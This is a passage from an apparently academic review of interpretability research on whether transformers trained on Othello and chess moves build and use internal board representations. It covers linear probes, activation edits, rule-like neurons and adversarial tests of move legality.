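With these labels, the linear probes in *How High Is 0.6?* closed 92% of the gap between the score for the board without colour changes and a perfect score, and nonlinear probes did no better. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, made a similar comparison by fitting linear probes to their own network's activations and directly to the move lists. On a scale where 0 means guessing each square's most common label and 1 means no errors, the probes scored 0.79 on the move lists and 0.975 on the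 activations. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about the colours that a linear function can't get from the moves, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require of a learned world model.

Larger networks can also learn the board. Researchers trained seven existing language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, to predict Othello moves. The models learned very similar features, and identified the board layout with up to 99% accuracy in a test that used no labelled examples. This is good evidence that the original finding was not specific to one small network, but similarity between networks doesn't show whether the position decoded from any one of them is possible.

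### Changing one square

Accurate probes leave open whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Give the network part of a game and let the probes read the board, B.
2. Choose a square and change its disc from, say, white to black. Call the new board B′.
3. Partway through the network, change the activations at the latest move until the probe for that square reads the new colour.
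4. Let the network compute the next layer, change the activations again, and continue to the last layer.
5. Compare the predicted moves with the moves that are legal on B′.

In the third step, each small change to the activations x is

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far it is from B′, and α sets the size of the change. Training a probe adjusts the probe to fit the activations. Here the probe stays fixed, and the activations change to fit it.

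The fourth step has to repeat the edit because later layers also draw on information that the first edit didn't change. In one example, Li and colleagues edited the fifth layer to change the colour of the disc on C4, but one layer later the probe decoded the original colour again. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the new colour lasted. Starting at the fourth layer worked best, because earlier layers don't represent the board reliably and an edit near the end leaves the network too little computation to work out the new moves.

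For the fifth step, suppose N moves are legal on B′. Li and colleagues took the network's N most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The table gives the average number of errors per case. It also includes some averages from similar experiments by Nanda and colleagues.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
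| Li and colleagues: change a colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: change a colour, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a colour, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Nanda and colleagues: undo a colour change from the last move | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Each of the first two rows averages 1,000 cases. Because the test compares N predictions with N legal moves, every illegal move predicted takes the place of a legal one, so a case with any error has at least two. The average of 0.12 errors for reachable boards therefore means that at most 6% of those cases contained an error, and the average of 0.06 for unreachable boards means at most 3% did. In the remaining cases, the network's top N moves were exactly the legal moves on the edited board.

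This is strong evidence that the network uses the board, because the edits were computed only to change the probe's reading, without using the legal moves on B′. If the network ignored the information the probe found, there would be no reason for its predicted moves to change to match those legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradual search with a single addition. Their linear probes give a vector for each label on each square. Adding a square's "mine" vector at every layer turns an opposing disc there into the player's own. This worked about as well as the original method. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, also got nearly perfect results from simple linear edits.

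Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can also read which discs have just changed colour (last row of the table). Subtracting the vector for one such change should produce the moves that would be legal if that disc had kept its old colour. It largely does, though with more errors than editing the colour directly.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. The squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in a row, only the first mattered. This is correct under the rules, because the move still traps the first disc if one further along already belongs to the player.

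### Boards that no game can reach

Li and colleagues included unreachable boards as a harder test, because they can't have occurred in training. The network did no worse on them than on reachable boards. But the reachable set may also contain unreachable boards, because according to Brodjian and colleagues, the original implementation doesn't guarantee that an edited board is reachable.

Brodjian and colleagues settled the matter for their own edits by exhaustive search. They took 1,000 positions after 20 moves and changed the colour of one disc in each. Some legal game led to the new board in 441 cases and none did in 555, while the search could not decide the other four. They then looked only at the squares where the edit made a move legal or illegal. If u is the distance of the network's predictions from the right answer for the original board, and e is their distance from the right answer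 for the edited board, the score is

(u − e) / (u + e)

The score runs from −1, when the predictions fit the original board, to +1, when they fit the edited one. At 0.8, the predictions are nine times as far from the original answer as from the edited one. Without an edit, the score was −0.93. Three editing methods scored between 0.79 and 0.84 on both reachable and unreachable boards.

Nanda and colleagues tried another kind of impossible board by erasing a disc, which leaves one disc too few for the number of moves played. Li and colleagues' gradual method reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.11, and adding the "empty" vector was about as effective.

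These results rule out that the network simply recalls which moves were legal in positions it has seen, but not that it recalls smaller patterns. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of squares that run out from it in at most eight directions. Each line has at most seven squares, and so at most 3⁷ = 2,187 arrangements, few enough to learn from 20 million games. A board can be unreachable even if every line on it is familiar. A network that judged each line separately, whether by a general rule or from memory, would therefore do as well on unreachable boards as on reachable ones. It would still be using the board, but its success would be little evidence of how generally it had learned the rules.

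Success on unreachable boards also shows that the activations can represent positions that no legal game can produce. If they could hold only reachable boards, edits to unreachable ones should have failed or changed other squares until the board was possible again. This isn't a defect, since a wooden Othello board can also hold any arrangement of discs and players can still use it to keep track of a game. The rules for the next move apply to any arrangement, and nothing in training pushed the network to rule any out.

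When a board decoded from an unedited run is legal, that is probably because the network computed it fairly accurately from a legal list of moves. The board's legality is therefore evidence about that computation, but not evidence that the network represents the constraints on which boards can occur.

Philosophers have drawn conclusions of different strength from these experiments. Freeborn takes the probes to show that Othello-GPT has an "accurate-but-imperfect" model of the board and the edits to show that it uses the model, and concludes that it understands the game systematically. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network has acquired a representation of the board and uses it for prediction, but is more cautious about Andrew Ng's inference. Ng, an AI researcher, cited the Othello work to support the claim that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified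 claim that they understand the world. A system may reason well with one model and still lack a particular way of acquiring another. The paper's narrower conclusion seems right, because the edits test only the network's use of this one board representation.

### When edits fail

One objection to editing several layers in a row is that little of the network remains to respond. Such edits also don't fit well with the formal definition of a world model, which splits the network at a single layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss this problem and note that editing one layer also had some effect in the original experiment. They compare the activations to scratch paper on which several layers gradually write the board and from which they also read it.

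Brodjian and colleagues provide better evidence that the result doesn't depend on overwriting the board repeatedly. One of their methods edits the network's activations only once, making the smallest change that gets the linear probe to read the edited board. It scored 0.82 in the middle of the network, after the fourth or fifth layer, and failed from the sixth layer on. Layers before this middle point are still collecting information from previous moves, and later ones work out the legal moves without retrieving more information from them.

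The board can be readable in a network without being editable. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that even networks with one layer and one attention head contain linear information about the board, but that Othello-GPT used such information only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

Brodjian and colleagues produced a more extreme case with one variant of the game, in which players place discs as usual but trapped discs keep their colour. Every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. Probes decoded this board perfectly, even from a network with random weights, but every attempt to edit it failed. The decoded boards would pass any test of legality or transition consistency, and the network's moves would agree with them, even though the network never needs to represent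 colour separately from position. Decoded boards can therefore be perfectly consistent even if the network doesn't use the colours.

An edit can also fail because of the method used to make it. In a second variant, discs again keep their colour, but colour matters because a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own. Probes read the board well, but edits based on them failed. Brodjian and colleagues then trained a small network to do the reverse of a probe, producing activations from a board. When they trained it on a single point in the game and overwrote the Othello model's activations with its output, the predicted moves changed as intended, with a score of 0.86. The Othello model could therefore use an edited board, but the probes had not supplied the right directions for editing it.

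*MetaOthello* (2026) found the opposite in networks trained on more than one version of the game. Probes trained on one version edited boards in another nearly as well as that version's own probes, even when the two sets of probe vectors were only moderately similar. Similarity between two sets of probes is therefore a poor guide to whether they can edit the same board.

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested edits on a chess network in nearly 500,000 cases. They found the square the network was most likely to name next and subtracted the probe's vector for the piece on it, which should make the square empty. On average, the network then gave 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal with the piece gone, compared with 41.0% without the edit. On the real board, it gave 99.7% to legal moves.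 A random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the size of the change does not explain the edit's effect.

Davis and colleagues also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These edits did little better than no edit. The autoencoders are trained without labels, so their features need not correspond to particular pieces on particular squares.

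The 88.8% is weaker evidence than the error counts for Othello. It measures how much probability goes to illegal moves but not whether any legal moves are missing. An edit that merely made the network avoid the square it had rated most probable would score well, because most other moves remain legal when one piece disappears. One example is more convincing. After White's king's pawn and Black's queen's pawn had each advanced two squares, the network gave 75.8% of its probability to White capturing the black pawn. Davis and colleagues then edited four squares at once, as if Black had advanced the king's pawn instead. This made the capture impossible and blocked White's king's pawn. The network gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving White's queen's pawn.

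They also report that the network's activations are more alike for two games that reach the same chess position by different move orders than for random pairs of games, especially in later layers. This would help explain why the same edit can work at different points in a game. But such games often share most of their moves, so some of the similarity may come from those moves rather than the position.

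### What happens to the other squares

An edit to one square is supposed to leave the other 63 unchanged. Li and colleagues suggested that it might change some of them, and tried adding a penalty for such changes, but this did not clearly help. In this experiment, there were 0.22 errors per case in the predicted moves without the penalty, and between 0.19 and 0.77 with penalties of different strengths. No one seems to have published a count of how many other squares decode differently after an edit.

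The predicted moves provide some indirect evidence about whether an edit changes other discs. If it often changed discs that affect the legal moves, the network could hardly have got every move right in at least 94% of cases. But many unintended changes would go unnoticed, since even the intended change alters the legality of only about two moves on average, and some changes of colour alter none. Edits probably have some side effects, because Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found that squares close together on the board have similar vectors. Adding the vector for one square should therefore shift the readings for its neighbours a little, though perhaps not enough to change any labels.

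Side effects on other squares would be easy to count, but the result would depend on the probe. The single edit by Brodjian and colleagues sets the linear probe's reading of all 64 squares to the edited board, so the same probe at the same layer would find no side effects, whatever happened in the rest of the network. A fair test would use separately trained probes and also read the board in later layers. If the other squares stayed the same even when the edited board was unreachable, that would show directly that the network stores them independently. If they changed in ways that made the board reachable again, the network would have some way of keeping its squares consistent.

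The edits also barely test transition consistency, since most of them apply only to the next prediction. After another move, Othello-GPT recomputes the board from a move list that does not include the edit. Brodjian and colleagues could make an edit last over several steps by also rewriting the history, but their scores cover only one step.

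## Othello: how the board is computed and whether the rules are followed

Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a game one move at a time. In 2024, four researchers traced parts of what the network does instead. Their best guess was that it adds up many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also contains a single compact procedure.

### A rule that is often wrong

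The team mostly studied Othello-GPT's neurons, of which there are 2,048 in each layer. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations and "fires" (gives a large output) only when that sum is high. It then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its output, to the activations. Comparing this vector with the vectors of the linear probes shows which squares the neuron pushes towards "mine" or "yours".

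The team's note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one neuron in the second layer. It involves four squares in a column, running from A4 on the top edge through B4 and C4 to D4 in the centre. When someone plays A4, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning belonging to the player who has just moved. This is often right, because a disc on A4 can trap discs in the column below, but it may instead trap discs along the edge or a diagonal.

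In 13 of 50 test games, B4 or C4 did not belong to that player after the move. In six of the 13, one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron stayed off. In the other seven, at least one of them held a disc of the other player, and the neuron fired anyway. The rule is therefore:

A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied → push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours"

The rule depends on whether the squares are occupied but not on who owns the discs. The note also shows how the network checks B4. Three attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) in the first layer detect whether B4 appears earlier in the move list. If it doesn't, another neuron fires and suppresses the one that implements the rule. The note doesn't trace how the network checks C4.

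In the seven games where the rule misfired, it pushed nine squares toward the wrong owner. Later layers corrected all of them. The probes' probability for the right owner rose above 80% after the second layer for one square, after the fourth for five and after the fifth for three. In one game, the probes read B4 and C4 as "yours" after the third layer and as "mine" after the fifth. A legality check on the board decoded after the third layer might well have missed the mistake, since a column of discs in one colour is possible in Othello.

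In the game where the team found this rule, it accounts for only 20–25% of the shift in the reading of C4, which went from roughly even odds to "yours" between the first and second layers. The neuron supplied about 37% of that shift, and about 60% of the neuron's activity came from A4 having just been played. Two neurons with similar effects supplied another 30%. The claim that the whole board comes from rules like this is an extrapolation, but it fits the probe readings in other games. The readings of many squares there rise and fall from layer to layer, as they would if the model were adding up the outputs of many fallible rules.

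Some of the computation doesn't seem to rely on local rules. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, also looked for such rules. A typical one holds when a given number of discs in one direction must change colour before the line reaches a disc of the player who has just moved. But Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that Maar also identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from earlier moves to later ones across the whole board. They describe these circuits as explicitly not rule-based. This is partial evidence that the model doesn't use only local rules, but it doesn't show that the circuits amount to a full procedure for updating the board.

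### From discs to legal moves

Once the network has a board, it still has to find the legal moves. For a square s, a direction d and a line of n trapped discs, the rule is:

legal(s) = empty(s) and, for some d and some n ≥ 1, yours(s + d), …, yours(s + nd) and mine(s + (n + 1)d)

The combinations of s, d and n give 1,036 board patterns. The team tested how well neurons detect these patterns on 60,000 boards. They scored each neuron by F1, which is 1 if the neuron fires in every position it should and in no others. They found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99, each for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal.

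Such neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers alone cover 75.2% of the patterns. Counting every neuron with a score above 0.9 raises this to 90.6%. The true coverage is probably higher, because the total of 1,036 patterns includes 76 for the four centre squares, where nobody can play. Excluding those 76 raises the two shares to about 81% and 98%.

The team then switched these neurons off one at a time in games where their patterns occurred. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised the probability of every other move by 0.03 points. With ten legal moves, each should get about 10%, so a 1.5-point drop is small, perhaps because several neurons correspond to the same move.

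In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 percentage points on average, so these neurons lower the probability of legal moves. The team suspects that this comes from training on random games, where every legal move should get the same probability. That would make sense, because something has to keep a move that three lines make legal from getting a higher probability than a move that only one line makes legal.

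Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played. The move number alone helps predict which moves are legal, because corners can't be legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later. It is still unclear how the network uses these neurons.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules. For every neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict how strongly the neuron would fire, using a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. With at most four questions in a row, the trees predicted more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. The network still predicted legal moves well when such neurons were replaced with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when the neurons were removed instead.

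They also tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern (the target) and compared positions where only the target made the move legal with positions where only the other pattern did. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block.

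| Effect on the move's probability | Target pattern | Other pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average fall, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter more for the pattern their trees describe. But in about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

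All these rules still work through a representation of the board. The trees take the state of the board as input, so a good fit means that the neuron responds to discs and not only to the list of moves. Singh and colleagues also removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations after the sixth layer and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels, so a linear probe can't find a second copy of the board at that layer. The local rules seem to update and use a single representation of the board, and a world model can be made of heuristics like these.

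### Why a parallel procedure looks like a list of rules

One reply in the discussion of the team's findings was that any fast parallel computation looks like many local checks. For example, a person adds two long binary numbers from right to left, carrying as needed, but a circuit with a small, fixed number of steps can find all the carries at once. A position receives a carry if some lower position has two 1s and every position in between has at least one 1. Each check is simple and the circuit doesn't work from right to left, but the result is always correct.

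The formula for legal moves has the same form, with one condition on the far end of a line and another on every square in between. A network that implemented the rule exactly could therefore contain the kind of pattern neurons that the team found. According to the reply, such a circuit counts as an algorithm if a short description generates all of its checks. The 1,036 patterns meet this criterion because one line of notation can list them all.

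The rule about A4 is harder to defend in this way, because it ignores who owns the discs and is sometimes wrong. But rough guesses that later layers correct may be close to the best solution available to a transformer. While processing one move, a layer can use only what earlier layers computed for previous moves. A component that worked out exactly which discs each move flips would need the finished board from the move before, and the board isn't mostly settled until about the sixth layer. Early layers therefore have to work with partly computed boards.

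This reply weakens the argument that a network using local rules has no algorithm, but it doesn't show that the network has one. Although a researcher can summarise the patterns in one line, the network may have learned each of them separately. Its tokens start as unrelated vectors, so what it learns about one corner of the board need not apply to another. A direct test would be to leave some patterns out of training altogether and see whether the network still gets the moves that depend on them right. Withholding an opening, as the original experiment did, doesn't test this, because the same patterns still occur in other games.

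We would also expect different errors under the two views. An exact parallel procedure would make none, but Othello-GPT's top choice is illegal about once in 10,000 moves. The team suggested checking whether those mistakes occur in rare positions where the heuristics fail.

### The same board after different openings

If a network tracks the board, the order of moves that led to a position shouldn't affect which moves the network treats as legal next. Vafa and colleagues tested this on the two original Othello networks with their compression and distinction scores, which compare the continuations a network accepts after different histories. They also replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones and counted how many games stayed legal to the end.

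| Test | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The network trained on random games does very well, but the one trained on championship games almost never treats two move sequences alike when they lead to the same board. Some of this failure may be due to the 1% threshold for accepting a move, which is a particular problem for networks trained on games between people.

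The test with replaced moves is better evidence because it has no threshold. With a 1% chance of replacement per move, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one replaced move. Since 34% of games included an illegal move, roughly three-quarters of the games with a replacement later went wrong. This is close to what the network's ordinary error rate would produce, since at 5.17% per move on new games, about 80% of games would include an illegal move over another 30 moves. Without replacements, the network follows its own preferred moves and never makes an illegal one, but that is weak evidence of how it handles other positions.

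Random games cover a wider range of positions than expert games, but the random-game network also trained on about 180 times as many games. This comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it doesn't show that a network learns less about the board from expert play than from random play.

### Different boards with the same legal moves

A network trained only to predict legal moves is not directly trained to distinguish two boards that allow the same moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for signs that networks treat such boards as the same. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded which labels it then predicted for other positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

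If a network organises games by their boards, it should make the same prediction for two move orders that reach the same board, and unrelated predictions for two different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game did not improve either score.

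Boards with the same legal moves were the hardest to tell apart. The transformer scored 0.458 on them and 0.625 on boards with different legal moves, and four other kinds of network showed the same tendency. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on which moves are legal more than on the board itself, and cite the analysis of local rules as support.

This tendency explains very little of the low score, however. The transformer scored 0.624 on all pairs of different boards, almost the same as on pairs with different legal moves, so at most about 1% of the pairs can have had the same legal moves. Nearly all the confusion was therefore between boards that allow different moves. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could make a network's predictions for them similar even if it represented every disc correctly.

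Vafa and colleagues also trained a network with a different architecture, Mamba, to predict the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves were often exactly right. They suggest that the network recovers just enough of the board to work out the next move. But a single wrong colour often leaves the legal moves unchanged, so the result should be compared with the effect of randomly scattered errors.

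Some of their other results suggest the opposite. They trained the networks to predict which player has more discs, something the legal moves don't determine. The transformer already trained to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Learning to predict moves had evidently given the first transformer a good deal of usable information about disc colours.

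### How often the network breaks the rules

Othello-GPT's top choice is almost always legal, but its lower-ranked choices are less reliable. Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by drawing each move at random according to the network's probabilities. The network made at least one illegal move in 11.5% of the games, which works out to about one illegal move in every 500. They also report that the probability of an illegal move rises to 7.1% by move 58. This is the cumulative chance of an illegal move up to that point, averaged over the games that are still legal, and the chance at any single late move is far lower.

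They then tested whether the activations indicate that a move breaks the rules. In real games, they replaced one move with one of three kinds of illegal move: a move onto an occupied square, a move onto an empty square that traps no discs, or a move that is legal only for the other player. A linear probe on the activations after the sixth layer distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Another probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate for moves onto occupied squares, which is odd because whether a square is occupied is the easiest thing to work out from a list of moves.

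Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. If zₜ is the vector of activations after move t, the network's step at that move has length

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

Steps tend to be unusually short around an illegal move. The detector compares each step with the usual length at that stage of a legal game, then compares the average over the four steps starting at the suspect move with the average over the four before it.

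The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one, is 0.68 overall, compared with 0.5 for chance. It is 0.76 for moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for moves on occupied squares. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raises the overall figure to about 0.75.

This detector is too weak to catch the network's own mistakes. At the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose, it flags 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones. If one move in 500 is illegal, only about one in 240 flagged moves would be illegal. The detector might do even worse in practice, because the experimenters supplied the illegal moves in the test. The network may give an illegal move a high probability because its representation of the board is wrong in a way that makes the move look legal, and its activations might then show nothing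 unusual.

One of their smaller experiments comes closer to testing transition consistency. They took 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc and compared each with another legal move from the same position that did not flip that disc. On average, the probe's reading of the disc differed by 14 logits between the two moves. That is the difference between odds of about 1,100 to 1 that one player owns the disc and the same odds that the other does. The probe's reading of a disc therefore depends strongly on whether the move flips it. But the figure is an average for one disc per move, so it does not show how often the whole decoded board changes as the rules require.

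### Two sets of rules in one network

The same list of moves can lead to different boards under different rules. *MetaOthello* trains networks on mixtures of two games, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. Many openings are legal in both games but produce different boards, so a network has to allow for both boards until a move rules out one of the games.

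The network tracks the boards of ordinary Othello and the variant mostly with a shared representation, and uses a small circuit for the differences. Part of the fourth layer writes information about the squares where the two boards differ and almost nothing about the others. A single attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on. The researchers edited the circuit during openings that fit both games and looked at moves that are legal in only one of them. Without the edit, 48% of the probability on such moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Editing the circuit to favour ordinary Othello raised this to 68%, and editing it to favour the variant lowered it to 1%. The same kind of edit to another head in the fifth layer had no effect.

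A simpler edit in the fifth layer also shifted the predicted moves towards the variant, but barely changed the accuracy of the variant's board probes. The edit affects which rules the network applies, so the moves can change a great deal while the decoded board stays nearly the same. A mismatch between the two therefore does not necessarily mean that the probe or the board is wrong.

To test whether a network learns the same structure when the moves have different names, the researchers also trained on a mix of ordinary Othello and a version in which every square has another square's token. The probe vectors for the two versions were unrelated at first, with an average similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors. The researchers take this as evidence of one abstract structure. The result is also consistent with two separate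 copies of the board that have the same internal layout, since a rotation could map one copy onto the other.

In a third mixture, the second game has a different starting position, and trapped discs leave the board instead of changing colour. Of 20 million random games, only about 19 would still fit both sets of rules after ten moves. When a longer sequence fits both, the network treats it as ordinary Othello. Probes for ordinary Othello then get about 99% of squares right, while probes for the other game get 67%. Pushing the second layer towards the other game raises the latter's accuracy to 77%. Because these probes are accurate on typical games of their kind, the errors here come at least partly from the network applying the wrong rules.

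## Chess: when the decoded board and the move disagree

In chess networks, as in Othello-GPT, editing the decoded board changes the predicted moves. But in one large group of chess networks, most of the illegal moves that researchers provoked were also illegal on the decoded board. Either those networks don't use the board, they use it badly, or the probes decoded it from the wrong place.

### Finding the pieces and removing them

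The first of these studies, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, located pieces without probes. Its notation gives only the starting and ending squares of a move, so g1f3 doesn't show that the piece is a knight. For some networks, the researchers added the piece's letter before 15% of the moves in training. They could then give the network a game without letters, add an N, and check whether the network's next token was the square of a knight that could move.

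With 200,000 training games, the network predicted a correct square in all 1,000 test positions when the letter matched the piece that moved next in the real game, and in 99.6% when the letter stood for another type of piece. Predicting legal moves was harder. A network trained without letters predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time when given the starting square of the real next move, and 91.9% of the time when given the square of another piece that could move.

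The types of error changed with more training. With 15,000 training games, 168 of 1,000 predictions were moves that the piece on the square could never make, such as a rook moving diagonally, but with 200,000 games there was only one. Moves through another piece fell less sharply, from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 12. Learning which piece stands on a square was evidently easier than learning the rules that involve several pieces.

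In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) used probes and edits to the networks' activations. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games. Linear probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the 8-layer network and 99.6% in the 16-layer network, compared with about 75% in networks with random weights. The probes were most accurate at the sixth of 8 layers and around the twelfth of 16.

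In 5,000 positions, Karvonen identified the piece the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations in several layers. He then sampled five moves from the network and checked them against the real board and against a board without that piece.

| Network | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal with the piece removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
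| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The last column has the same weakness as the later experiment by Davis and colleagues, since a network that merely avoided the piece would score well. But such a network's moves would also be legal on the real board, and at least 8.6% of the 8-layer network's moves (90.4% minus 81.8%) and 6.6% of the 16-layer network's were legal only with the piece gone. A typical case would be another piece moving to the vacated square. Avoidance can't explain such moves, so the edits are good evidence that these networks use the board.

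The edits were not clean. In one example, deleting a pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

### Opponents that play only legal moves

High legal-move rates come from ordinary games, which cover few of the positions that legal play can reach. Balogh and Jelasity therefore searched for positions in which networks fail. Let V(h) be the set of legal moves after a history h, and m(h) the network's most probable next move. The network is sound if

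m(h) ∈ V(h) for every legal history h after which the game is not over

No number of successful games can prove soundness, but a single counterexample refutes it. Soundness doesn't require the network to be able to produce every legal move. It is at least possible in principle, whereas theoretical results rule out learning even some simple formal languages exactly from examples alone.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million weights. They used six collections of games: 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games with the chess engine Stockfish as White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. For each collection, they trained four networks with different objectives:

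- **Next token:** predict the move that was played.
- **Legal distribution:** give equal probability to every square with a movable piece, then to every square that the chosen piece can reach.
- **Next token with a board probe:** predict the move, while a linear probe trained at the same time predicts the board from the last layer.
- **Legal distribution with a board probe:** the same addition to the second objective.

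Each network then played Black against five opponents, starting from 1,000 openings of ten moves (counting each player's turn as a move). Every opponent played only legal moves. The strongest looked one move ahead and picked the move a that made some illegal reply b as probable as possible:

a = argmax over a ∈ V(h) of [ max over b ∉ V(ha) of P(b | ha) ]

Another opponent chose the move that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate. A third, taken from the work on taxi routes, chose the move that the network rated least probable. Of the last two, one played at random and the other chose the legal move for White that the network rated most probable.

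On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time, but none was sound. The table shows the results for the network trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games. That network made legal moves 99.86% of the time on test games. The last column is the share of games with an illegal move divided by half the average game length, because the network made about half the moves.

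| Opponent's choice of move | Network fails | By an illegal move | By ending the game wrongly | Average moves | Illegal moves per 1,000 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes an illegal reply likely | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 51.5 | 17.3 |
| Makes the probe wrong | 54.1% | 13.4% | 38.2% | 43.9 | 6.1 |
| Least likely move | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 96.7 | 5.3 |
| Network's favourite | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 46.7 | 2.6 |
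| Random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 106.5 | 1.7 |

At the error rate on test games, about 4% of games with 26 replies would contain an illegal move, but the strongest opponent made the network fail in 97.2% of games. About half of those failures were false predictions that the game was over, which also break the rules but are a different mistake from moving a piece illegally.

The two kinds of failure account for only 25.7% of games against the random opponent, although the network failed in 67.3%. Many of the other failures may come from games that ran past 150 moves, the longest in training. Balogh and Jelasity found that many networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that length, and suggest that those networks lack an abstract board representation independent of game length. A simpler explanation is that this type of transformer learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence,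 and the vectors for later places were never trained. When Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more networks with a design that encodes place in the sequence differently, some continued to predict legal moves beyond 150 moves but were still unsound.

Game length also distorts comparisons between training objectives. A random opponent beat the Lichess network trained on next tokens in 10.7% of games and the one trained on legal distributions in 91.4%, even though the latter was slightly better at making legal moves on test games. The next-token network's games lasted 50 moves on average, presumably because it often checkmated its opponent. The other network's games averaged 132 moves, so they often approached the limit.

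The networks trained on human games looked more robust when play began with openings from their training data. In these games, the strongest opponent beat the next-token Lichess network just under 40% of the time. Its win rate rose to 66.7%, 78.5% and 86.4% after 20, 40 and 60 random opening moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that good play had kept the games close to familiar positions and hidden the network's weaknesses.

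Poor play after a random opening doesn't by itself show that a network has lost track of the board. Karvonen's 16-layer network won 69.6% of its games against a weak setting of Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% after 20 random moves. Adding a vector for the difference between strong and weak players' games raised the second figure to 43.2%. The network had apparently been predicting how weak players would continue. Weak players still make legal moves, so this can't explain the network's illegal moves.

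### Checking the illegal moves on the decoded board

To see whether a wrong board led to an illegal move, Balogh and Jelasity checked whether each illegal move would have been legal on the decoded board. They used games against the opponent that tries to make the probe wrong. The table gives the share of illegal moves that were legal on the decoded board.

| Training games | Next token | Legal distribution | Next token, with probe | Legal distribution, with probe |
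| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 random | 38.6% | 47.7% | 36.5% | 46.0% |
| 2 million random | 27.9% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 25.9% |
| 10 million random | 14.4% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
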